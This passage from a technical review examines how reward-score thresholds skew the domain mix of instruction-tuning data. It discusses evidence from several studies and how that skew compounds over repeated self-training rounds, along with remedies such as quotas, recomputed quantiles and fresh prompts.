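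To repair the mix, the researchers identified the task categories whose share had fallen by more than a set amount. They added about 3,000 examples from those categories under looser rules, such as accepting a "good" prompt with a response in the top quarter for prompts of that grade. The results for Llama-3.1-8B were as follows.

| Training set | Examples | IFEval | GSM8K | HumanEval | HumanEval+ | Average of 14 benchmarks |
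|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu sample | 100,000 | 66.0 | 65.9 | 50.6 | 30.6 | 48.1 |
| SmolTalk sample | 100,000 | 65.7 | 67.7 | 52.4 | 34.5 | 48.9 |
| Quality-only selection | 80,000 | 64.4 | 66.6 | 48.8 | 32.4 | 48.3 |
| Task-aware selection | 83,000 | 63.9 | 69.5 | 51.2 | 32.4 | 48.6 |

The drop in coding performance is less clear than described in the paper. The quality-only model scored 1.8 points lower than the Tulu model on HumanEval, a difference of about three problems. On HumanEval+, which checks the same problems with more tests, it scored 1.8 points higher. It scored lower than the SmolTalk model on both benchmarks.

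#### Why coding might suffer when code scores well

If coding examples scored well, the filter probably did not reduce their share, so any loss in coding performance needs another explanation. Djuhera and colleagues suggest that weaker instruction following is the cause. They had found that this skill affects results on other benchmarks, and many of the examples that teach it fall under information seeking, advice seeking, creative writing and reasoning, all of which the filter reduced. A programming problem states its requirements in prose, so a model that follows instructions less well could write working code for the wrong task.

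The results with the repaired mix only partly support this explanation. On Llama, the extra examples raised HumanEval by 2.5 points and GSM8K by 2.8, but IFEval, the test of instruction following, fell by another 0.4. On SmolLM2-1.7B, IFEval rose from 49.2 to 52.5, but that model solves under 2% of HumanEval problems whatever the training data. Neither model therefore shows that the recovery in coding depends on a recovery in instruction following.

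Llama 3's strict code filter caused problems by removing hard prompts. That is a less likely cause here because difficulty had little effect on the rewards. The smaller dataset may have contributed, and so may chance, since the HumanEval result changed by only a handful of problems.

#### The full-size dataset

The task-aware recipe, applied to the full Tulu and SmolTalk datasets, produced TuluTalk, which has 808,000 examples. Llama averaged 51.6 after training on TuluTalk, 51.4 on SmolTalk, 50.3 on Tulu, and 50.7 on the two original datasets combined, which total nearly two million examples. TuluTalk also had the best average after further preference training. However, its HumanEval score of 56.5 was below Tulu's 58.5.

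This is good evidence that careful selection can replace a lot of data. It is weaker evidence that repairing the mix helps, because the researchers did not train on a full-size dataset without the repair. In the smaller experiment, the repair raised the average score by only 0.2 points on Llama and 0.3 on SmolLM2.

*ZGCM-1* (2026) found a similar pattern with a stricter filter, which left 1.145 million examples instead of 1.833 million. The average over six benchmarks rose from 68.0 to 68.8, but MATH-500 fell by 2.2 points. Of the two coding benchmarks, HumanEval+ rose by 2.6 points and MBPP+ fell by 0.4, so a drop on a single coding benchmark is weak evidence that a filter damaged coding.

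### The skew can go either way

Filtering Alpaca by ChatGPT's accuracy ratings removed coding examples more often than other examples. The reward model that scored Tulu would have favored the coding examples. A developer therefore can't assume that reward selection helps or hurts code without counting the coding examples it keeps.

Either the scorer or the pool could explain the reversal. ChatGPT may score code more harshly than the reward model does, or the older model behind Alpaca may have written worse code than the sources behind Tulu. Scoring both pools with both scorers would settle the question, but nobody has done so. The pool does matter to some extent, since the same reward model gave mathematics scores well above zero in Tulu but scores spread around zero in SmolTalk.

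### Comparisons at a fixed size

Mirza, Weber and Küch (2025) came closer to a fair test in *Stratified Selective Sampling for Instruction Tuning with Dedicated Scoring Strategy*. They sorted 707,000 examples into seven categories, including mathematics, coding and text generation, and scored each example by multiplying its difficulty by the quality of its response. One method took the 100,000 highest-scoring examples from the whole pool. Another fixed the number of examples from each category, grouped similar examples within it, and took the highest-scoring examples from each group.

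With the same scores and number of examples, the method with fixed category sizes gave the best average results across five base models and 13 benchmarks. It also beat training on the entire pool, though not on every model. But Mirza and colleagues did not test the category sizes without the grouping, so some or all of the gain may come from removing near-duplicates. Their pooled method was also less extreme than a raw threshold, because they used different quality scorers for different kinds of task and rescaled each to a common range before pooling.

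Other fixed-size comparisons have tested variety more generally.

- *MLLM-Selector* (2025), on training models to answer questions about images, kept the total at 665,000 examples. Selecting for a balance of score and diversity beat taking the top scores on every benchmark. But the top scores did not consistently beat the bottom ones either, so those scores may have been a poor guide to begin with.
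- *Train on Validation (ToV)* (2025) compared taking only the highest-scoring examples with taking half from the top and half at random. The half-random sets did better in three of five instruction-tuning setups and worse in two.

Choosing half the examples at random, as in the second comparison, is an easy way to reduce a skew. If 77% of the top-scoring examples come from a domain that makes up half the pool, a half-random set would be about 64% from that domain. But the random half gets no benefit from the scores, which may be why neither method won consistently.

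#### Choosing the mix before the examples

Zhang, Wang and Li (2026), in *Pick the Mixture, Not the Samples*, argue that scoring examples separately cannot find the best set, because examples change one another's value. They write the value of a set of examples S as

u(S) ≈ Σ vⱼ + Σ φᵢⱼ,

where vⱼ is the value of example j alone and φᵢⱼ is the extra value, positive or negative, of training on i and j together. In their data, examples from different domains tended to reinforce each other, while examples from the same domain were partly redundant. Leaving out interactions among three or more examples cost little accuracy in the roughly 100 groups of three that they measured.

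Suppose a mathematics example is worth 1 and a writing example is worth 0.8. Overlap subtracts 0.1 for each pair from the same domain, and each pair from different domains adds 0.05. The developer can keep four examples.

| Mathematics : writing | Separate values | Overlap within domains | Gain between domains | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 : 0 | 4.0 | −0.6 | 0 | 3.40 |
| 3 : 1 | 3.8 | −0.3 | 0.15 | 3.65 |
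| 2 : 2 | 3.6 | −0.2 | 0.20 | 3.60 |
| 1 : 3 | 3.4 | −0.3 | 0.15 | 3.25 |

A pooled threshold would select four mathematics examples because each scores higher than any writing example. An even split does better, and a three-to-one split does best.

Zhang and colleagues find the mix by training on trial mixtures, measuring the results, and fitting a model that predicts how well other mixtures would do. They then take the highest-scoring examples within each domain. The improvement over the base model was 20% to 54% larger than with eight other methods, including one that ranks examples by quality and complexity and one that samples by domain.

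This supports choosing the mix deliberately and using scores only within domains. It is not conclusive for reward scores, because the method ranks examples by their estimated effect on the evaluation tasks rather than by reward. The method's trial runs also show which mixtures help on those tasks, which is an advantage over a plain reward threshold. A developer without a clear set of target tasks could not fit the prediction.

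### Languages

Languages are a useful test of how sensitive a model is to its data mix, because each example's language is usually obvious. *Centurio* (2025), a study of models that handle images and text, varied the share of English in a fixed amount of training data and split the rest equally among 99 other languages. Results were best for every group of languages when English made up between 25% and 75% of the data.

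Each of the other languages gets about 0.76% of the data when English makes up 25%, and about 0.25% when English makes up 75%. Giving low-resource languages more than an equal share brought no benefit. Those languages tended to gain from a lower share of English, but the tasks that covered most of them were also the ones that benefited from multilingual training, so the two effects are hard to separate.

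None of this evidence comes from applying a reward threshold to a multilingual pool. *LangGPS* (2025), which selects multilingual fine-tuning data by how clearly a model separates the languages, illustrates selection strategies with the same mix of languages for each. Keeping the mix fixed is sensible for comparing strategies, but it leaves out the effect of letting the scores determine the mix.

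Benchmarks can also fail to detect the harm. *FineVision* (2025) cites earlier work in which restricting web data to English raised scores on benchmarks centered on Western countries but made the models worse at understanding other cultures and at serving poorer groups. A developer who tests only in English could measure an improvement and miss the harm to other users.

### How large a change matters

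A simple model gives a sense of scale. Suppose two skills matter equally, each improves with the logarithm of the number of examples from its own domain, and neither domain helps the other. An even split is then best. Giving one domain a share a of the data costs as much average performance as shrinking an evenly split dataset to a fraction

2√(a(1 − a))

of its size.

In the earlier bell-curve example, giving one domain 77% of the data does as much harm as losing 16% of an evenly split dataset, which better responses could easily make up for. A share of 87% is equivalent to losing a third of the data, and 95% to losing 56%. A strong skew therefore shows up in average performance much more clearly than a moderate one, which can be nearly invisible there. The effect is easier to see in the smaller domain, which has only a tenth of the examples it would have had under an even split when the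 larger one has 95%.

Training on one real domain can also help or hurt performance in another. *NebulaExp-8B* (2026) varied the mix of domains while holding the total at 150,000 examples. It found that more code raised accuracy on MATH-500, a math benchmark, from 88.6% to 91.0% but did not improve results on LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark. A developer who knew only that the share of code had increased would have expected coding to improve rather than math.

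In *When Data is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) report an extreme case, though with DPO instead of supervised fine-tuning. They took two models already fine-tuned on Tulu and trained them further on code-only preference data.

| Benchmark | Llama-3.1-8B: before | Llama-3.1-8B: after | Qwen-2.5-7B: before | Qwen-2.5-7B: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (coding) | 57.9 | 70.7 | 72.7 | 84.5 |
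| ARC-C (science questions) | 55.0 | 45.1 | 59.2 | 59.6 |
| WinoGrande (common sense) | 76.4 | 69.9 | 73.2 | 70.5 |
| IFEval (instruction following) | 72.5 | 69.9 | 68.1 | 71.1 |
| Average of all 14 benchmarks | 50.1 | 50.2 | 56.6 | 58.1 |

Llama lost about ten points on science questions, but its overall average barely moved because gains in coding offset the losses. Qwen lost much less. So the same one-sided dataset can damage one model's other skills while leaving another's mostly intact, and an average over benchmarks may hide the damage.

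### When an uneven mix is better

The pool's original domain proportions often reflect which prompts were easy to collect, so restoring them after selection doesn't necessarily produce the right mix. Equal shares are also arbitrary because they depend on how the domains are divided. Splitting "mathematics" into algebra and geometry, for example, would give it two shares instead of one.

In the logarithmic model, the best share for a domain is proportional to how much the developer values skill in that domain times how quickly that skill improves with data. A company building a coding assistant should want a coding-heavy set. A developer of a general-purpose model may give few examples to a domain that the base model already handles well. DART-Math's gains came from a deliberately uneven mix, with far more solutions to hard problems than to easy ones.

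An uneven mix also makes sense when one domain has few good responses. Mirza and colleagues built a pool in which two of their seven categories supplied about 96% of the examples, then selected 25,000. Their method rebalanced the categories, but the trained model did no better than one trained on a random sample. The five scarce categories had only about 15,000 examples in total, so giving them a large part of the training set would have limited how selective the method could be. The researchers tested only this one skew and caution against drawing broad conclusions from it. When a domain has so few good examples, collecting or generating new ones may help more than lowering the standard for existing ones.

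## Whether repeated rounds of selection make the skew grow

Giving one domain 77% of the training data may do little harm, but that share may change if a developer selects data in several rounds. How it changes depends mainly on where the next round's prompts come from. In a fixed-prompt loop such as RAFT, the latest model answers prompts from the same dataset every round. In a recycled-prompt loop, the developer takes the next prompts from the selected data or has a model write new ones using those data as examples.

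With fixed prompts, the skew does not build on itself through the prompt mix. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Task-Centric Theory for Iterative Self-Improvement with Easy-to-Hard Curricula*, describe a loop that draws questions from a distribution p₀ each round and keeps the answers that pass a check. If the model in round t answers question q acceptably with probability αₜ(q), then q's share of the accepted data is

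p₀(q) αₜ(q) / Zₜ,

where Zₜ is the average acceptance rate over all questions. The acceptance rates of earlier rounds don't appear. As long as success rates stay at 90% and 10%, the 9:1 ratio between an easy problem and a hard one is the same in round five as in round one.

Earlier rounds still matter indirectly because training changes the success rates. If the rates move to 95% and 30%, the ratio falls from 9:1 to about 3:1. If instead the model mostly gets better at what it already does well and the rates move to 99% and 5%, the ratio rises to about 20:1.

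### How recycled prompts compound the skew

Suppose a pool has N_A responses from domain A and N_B from domain B, and selection keeps fractions a and b of them. The selected data then contain aN_A and bN_B responses. If the next pool has the same proportions as the selected data, the odds of A against B are multiplied by a/b every round. After n rounds they are

(N_A / N_B) × (a/b)ⁿ.

In the earlier bell-curve example, the threshold kept 46.4% of A and 13.8% of B, so a/b is about 3.4. If A and B start with equal shares, A supplies 77% of the selected data after one round, 92% after two and 97% after three.

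This calculation assumes that the threshold and the score distributions never change. The next table relaxes those assumptions.

| What changes between rounds | A's share after round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77% | 92% | 97% |
| Developer resets the threshold to keep the top 30% | 77% | 93% | 98% |
| Scores in both domains rise by 0.5 a round, threshold fixed | 77% | 89% | 93% |
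| B's average closes half the remaining gap each round, threshold fixed | 77% | 85% | 88% |

The skew grows slightly faster when each round keeps a fixed top percentage of responses instead of using a fixed threshold. As high-scoring A responses fill the pool, the threshold rises from 1.09 to 1.35 in the second round, and a higher threshold favors A more strongly. If scores in both domains improve equally, the skew is unaffected under the percentage rule because the ranking stays the same. With a fixed threshold, the same improvement slows the skew's growth because more responses from both domains pass.

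If B catches up, the skew stops growing but doesn't go away. In the last row, A's share levels off at about 90%. Once the two retention rates are equal, selection preserves the pool's existing mix, so B regains its share only if its responses start to score higher than A's. Because A now gets most of the training data, the gap could also widen, and the skew would then grow faster than in the first row.

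### Self-training on fixed prompts

Ding, Xi and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Tail Narrowing in LLM Self-Improvement via Socratic-Guided Sampling*, argue that the skew toward easy problems grows over rounds even when the prompts stay the same. They call this tail narrowing, after the "tail" of problems that a model rarely solves. They trained four models for four rounds on the same mathematics problems. The first round used human-written solutions. In each later round, the latest model made eight attempts at every problem, and they fine-tuned the original base model on the correct attempts.

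The table gives average accuracy on the three datasets that supplied the training problems. For the last two columns, the researchers drew extra samples for problems that the model solved less than half the time. "Restarts" means that after failed attempts the model continued from the opening steps of a human-written solution.

| Model | Human solutions only | Self-training | With up to 128 extra attempts | With restarts |
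|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 21.0 | 21.5 | 23.8 | 25.9 |
| Llama3-8B | 37.3 | 36.9 | 37.6 | 41.6 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 50.0 | 52.2 | 52.4 | 55.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 28.3 | 25.2 | 28.3 | 31.2 |

Plain self-training barely helped two of the models and hurt Mistral-7B. It found a correct solution to only 53% to 80% of the problems, depending on the model. Extra attempts raised this to between 81% and 92%, and restarts to between 82% and 94%. Those ranges are too similar to explain why restarts did two to four points better than extra attempts. The human-written steps may have improved the solutions themselves.

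These results show that the skew exists and that correcting it helps, but they are weak evidence that it grows. Ding and colleagues' charts of difficulty and length compare the model's solutions with the original data and do not show how the mix changes from one round to the next.

Guo, Xi and colleagues (2025) tracked the skew across rounds in models that reason about images, in *Counteracting Matthew Effect in Self-Improvement of LVLMs through Head-Tail Re-balancing*. Over five rounds on the same 7,980 problems, those that the model solved on every attempt took up a growing share of the training data, while the share of those it solved a quarter of the time shrank. Some of this shift is progress, since a problem moves from the second group to the first when the model learns to solve it every time.

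Guo and colleagues' measurements of response length are harder to explain that way. In the first round, harder problems got longer responses. By the fifth, responses to the hardest problems had shrunk by 56.5%, to an average of 136 tokens, and were the shortest of all, while responses to the easiest had hardly changed. They retrained the original model each round, so the change must have passed from round to round through the selected responses. So a skew in the responses can build up even when the prompts are fixed.

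#### Whether weak domains catch up

Liu and colleagues' experiments suggest that catching up depends on how weak the model is initially. They ran three rounds of self-training on GSM8K and, separately, on a set of easier math problems.

| Model | GSM8K: before | GSM8K: after | Easier problems: before | Easier problems: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 3.0% | 2.7% | 18.9% | 36.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 27.5% | 30.7% | 85.1% | 92.8% |
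| Qwen3-32B | 38.6% | 43.8% | 97.9% | 96.7% |

If a developer had pooled equal numbers of attempts at each set, the smallest model would have produced about 6 times as many correct answers on the easier problems as on GSM8K before training, and 13 times as many afterwards. For the largest model, the ratio would have fallen from 2.5 to 2.2. These figures are only illustrative, because training on both sets together might have changed the results. Still, they fit Liu and colleagues' theory, in which self-training improves a model reliably only on problems of moderate difficulty. A domain where the model almost never succeeds yields too few examples to learn from.

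#### B-STaR

In *B-STAR*, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2024) tracked the variety of a model's solutions. They trained Mistral-7B on the MATH problems for nine rounds, each starting from the latest model and drawing 32 attempts per problem. When they selected solutions only by whether the answer was correct, single-attempt accuracy reached 23.0%, compared with 17.0% after ordinary fine-tuning. But the chance that at least one of 32 attempts was correct fell from 60.8% to 57.2%. That drop matters for later rounds because a hard problem stays in the training data only if some attempt succeeds.

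Their method, B-STaR, adjusts two settings before each round: the sampling temperature and the reward threshold. The reward adds a point for a correct answer to the score of a model that grades each step. B-STaR tries different settings on 600 problems and picks those with the highest average balance score. If selection keeps n responses to a problem, of which n′ are correct and distinct, that problem's score is

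min(n′/n*, 1) × n′/n,

where n* is the number of correct responses wanted per problem. With n* = 8, a problem with eight selected responses, all correct and distinct, scores 1, and so does one with 30. The cap keeps easy problems from dominating the average.

B-STaR raised its temperature from 0.5 in the first round to 1.1 by the fifth, because the model became more accurate but less varied. It lowered its threshold from 0 to −0.1 after the first round and kept it there, whereas ReST raises its threshold as training goes on. B-STaR reached 27.8% on single attempts and 67.2% with 32 attempts, compared with 23.2% and 62.6% for the same reward with fixed settings. Adjusting only the temperature gave 25.0% on single attempts, and adjusting only the threshold gave 24.6%. None of the fixed settings in a wider search did as well as adjusting both. Zeng and colleagues did not report the mix of difficulty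 levels in the selected data, so the gains may come from more varied solutions to the same problems.

### Models that write their own questions

The clearest evidence that the skew compounds comes from systems that generate new questions each round. In R-Zero, one copy of a model writes mathematics questions and another learns to solve them. Training rewards the first copy for questions that the second answers inconsistently, and reduces the reward when the questions are repetitive.

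In *Questioning the Questions*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that the five largest question types grew from 17.0% of R-Zero's questions in round one to 69.0% in round five. If these were the same five types throughout, the odds of a question belonging to one of them rose by a factor of about 1.8 per round. However, R-Zero also trains the question writer by reinforcement learning, so filtering is only part of the cause.

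R-Zero shows the effect of the filter alone on a different kind of skew, the share of flawed questions. By round five, only 39.5% of the questions it generated were valid, down from 76.5% in round one. The rest had missing conditions, contradictions or similar flaws. R-Zero trains the solver only on questions where the solver's answers agree moderately, and flawed questions tend to produce that level of agreement. This filter reduced the valid share from 39.5% to 27.6%, so flawed questions passed about 1.7 times as often as valid ones.

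R-Zero's average on seven mathematics benchmarks peaked at 49.1 in the third round. After ten rounds, the average was 11.6 points below the starting model's. Flawed questions contributed to the decline, as did narrowing. Li and colleagues trained one model on 1,273 questions, 507 of them flawed, and another on the same set with the flawed questions repaired. The model trained on the repaired set reached a final average of 49.9, compared with 46.5 for the other.

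Diversity measures based on wording can miss the narrowing. R-Zero detects repetition by comparing wording, which split the largest question type into 22 apparently different groups. *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (2026) found that such measures stayed flat while the question writer recycled similar questions.

When a model writes its own questions, their range does not always narrow over repeated rounds. In *AERO* (2026), the generated tasks clustered together for two rounds and then spread out over the next three. The evidence is the distances between tasks on a two-dimensional map, which only roughly show how varied the tasks are.

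### The theory of retraining on curated output

Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, prove what happens when a developer repeats this kind of selection indefinitely. In each round, the current model pₜ produces K samples, and a curator picks sample x_k with probability

e^(r(x_k)) / Σ e^(r(x_j)),

where r is the reward. The next model learns the distribution of the picked samples. When K is very large, this gives

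pₜ₊₁(x) = pₜ(x) e^(r(x)) / (average of e^r under pₜ).

Each round therefore multiplies the odds of sample x against sample y by e^(r(x) − r(y)). These odds compound in the same way as (a/b)ⁿ, but for individual samples instead of domains.

Ferbach and colleagues prove that, for any K of at least 2, the average of e^r rises to its maximum and the variance of e^r falls to zero. If the starting model gives the highest-reward samples positive probability, the loop converges to the starting distribution restricted to those samples. A domain whose best samples score even slightly below the maximum eventually disappears. Two domains that both reach the maximum survive in proportion to how often the starting model produced their top samples.

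The proofs assume that the reward has an upper limit and never changes, that the model can represent any distribution, and that each round supplies unlimited data. In practice, selection is repeated for only a few rounds on limited data, so the theory is a better guide to the direction of change than to its speed.

#### Whether the theory applies to fixed prompts

Ferbach and colleagues model whole samples, without separating prompts from responses. Their theory describes a recycled-prompt loop if each sample is a prompt together with its response and samples with different prompts compete. In that case, a prompt offset affects which prompts survive.

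If the prompts are fixed and each supplies the same number of winners, the theory applies to each prompt's responses separately. A score offset shared by all responses to a prompt doesn't affect which one the curator chooses, and the mix of prompts can't change. The responses to each prompt still narrow toward the highest-scoring ones. In practice, the same weights generate the responses to all prompts, so changes on one prompt can spread to others. The theory doesn't cover this spread.

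#### What fresh data changes

Ferbach and colleagues also analyze a loop that adds reference data, such as real examples, to the curated samples in every round. If curated samples make up less than 1/K of the training data, the model stays within a fixed distance of the reference distribution, no matter how many rounds are run. With λ curated samples for each reference sample, the Kullback–Leibler divergence is at most −log(1 − λ(K − 1)). For K = 2 and one curated sample for every two reference samples, the limit is about 0.69. The average of e^r is still higher than in the reference data, so adding reference data limits the skew but doesn't remove it.

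They tested this on an image generator trained on CIFAR-10, which has ten equally sized classes. The reward was an image classifier's confidence in its own answer, which doesn't deliberately favor any class. When they retrained only on curated images, the class shares drifted further apart over the rounds. When two thirds of the training images were real, the shares stayed roughly equal and the average reward still rose. The researchers kept 2,500 of every 50,000 generated images, or one in 20. If each choice was among 20 separate images, the theorem would guarantee stability only with less than 5% curated data, far below the one third used in the stable mix.

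Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, replace the fixed reward with human tastes that drift toward what the model shows people. Without reference data, any item with a large enough initial lead can take over, so the outcome depends on where the loop starts. With enough reference data, the loop reaches the same mix wherever it starts. Their general bound on how much is enough is very conservative. At a moderate setting for how sharply people choose, it guarantees convergence only if less than 1% of the training data is curated. A frozen reward model doesn't drift this way, but one that a developer keeps retraining on users' latest judgements might.

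Reference data also has less effect when people deliberately pick bad samples. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) found that a limited amount of real data did not protect a model against this.

### Remedies for repeated rounds

The table shows several remedies applied to the bell-curve example, assuming that the score distributions stay the same and that recycled prompts mirror the previous round's selected data.

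| Rule | A's share after round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled threshold, all prompts recycled | 77% | 92% | 97% |
| Pooled threshold, half the prompts fresh and balanced | 77% | 85% | 88% |
| Pooled threshold, all prompts fresh and balanced | 77% | 77% | 77% |
| Top 30% of each domain, recomputed every round | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| The same, but starting in round 2 | 77% | 77% | 77% |
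| Equal domain quotas, starting in round 2 | 77% | 50% | 50% |

#### Fresh prompts

Fresh prompts stop the skew from compounding, but each round of selection still creates some. With half the prompts fresh, A's share levels off at about 88%. If half the training data instead consisted of finished examples from a balanced source, added after selection so that the threshold could not filter them, A's share would level off at about 69%. Reusing the original prompts stops the compounding as well as collecting new ones does. Singh and colleagues reused the original prompts in ReST-EM, though they saw smaller gains after a couple of rounds and suspected overfitting to the small set of problems.

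When a model writes the prompts, a few human examples can have a similar effect. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) used a small set of human examples to guide the model that writes the questions. Its questions stayed varied and kept a stable length, while R-Zero's became repetitive and very long. Mishra (2026), in *Preventing Curriculum Collapse in Self-Evolving Reasoning Systems*, objects that this biases the questions toward topics that people chose. That bias may be an advantage for a developer who has chosen the mix deliberately.

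#### Fixed shares

Quotas can restore a mix that has already drifted. In the closest test in a fixed-prompt loop, Guo and colleagues repeated correct responses until every solved problem appeared equally often. In one setup, this cut the easiest level's share of the data from 51.1% to 24.8% and raised the hardest level's share from 1.5% to 6.6%. Final accuracy rose by 0.9 to 2.3 points in all four combinations of model and number of attempts. Discarding surplus responses to easy problems was less reliable. It raised accuracy in three of the combinations but lowered it by 1.7 points in the fourth.

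Prism, Mishra's method for generated questions, rewards variety without setting strict quotas. It divides mathematics into 128 groups of similar problems and counts how many of the question writer's questions fall in each group, carrying the counts over between rounds. A question in a group with no questions so far earns almost five times the reward of an equally suitable one in a group with three times the average count. Prism beat R-Zero by 4.0 points on the AMC benchmark, though it also changed how each new question writer starts.

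Li and colleagues' method, R-Quest, compares each question with eight others from the same batch and gives it no reward if any is of the same type. A question passes about 43% of the time if its type makes up 10% of the batch, but only 6% of the time if it makes up 30%, which works against a growing skew. In round five, the five largest types made up 24.0% of R-Quest's questions, compared with 69.0% of R-Zero's. R-Quest also screens out flawed questions, and after ten rounds its model scored 5.8 points above the starting model.

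#### Recomputed quantiles

Keeping the same top percentage of each domain preserves the mix, but the developer has to recompute the cut-offs every round. Suppose the first round's cut-offs keep 30% of each domain, and average scores then rise by 0.5 a round in domain A and 0.2 in domain B. If the developer kept using the old cut-offs, A's share of the selected data would grow to 57% in the second round and 67% in the third.

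Recomputing each domain's quantile cutoff can't undo an earlier skew, and if the question writer drifts toward one domain, the selected data will too. Quotas can correct both problems, but only while the weaker domain still has enough responses. Suppose each round's pool has 10,000 responses and the developer wants 1,500 from each domain. After one round with a pooled threshold, about 2,300 of the responses come from B, so the developer has to accept 65% of them to fill the quota, compared with 19% of A's. After two such rounds, only about 800 come from B, and the developer can't fill the quota without collecting new prompts.
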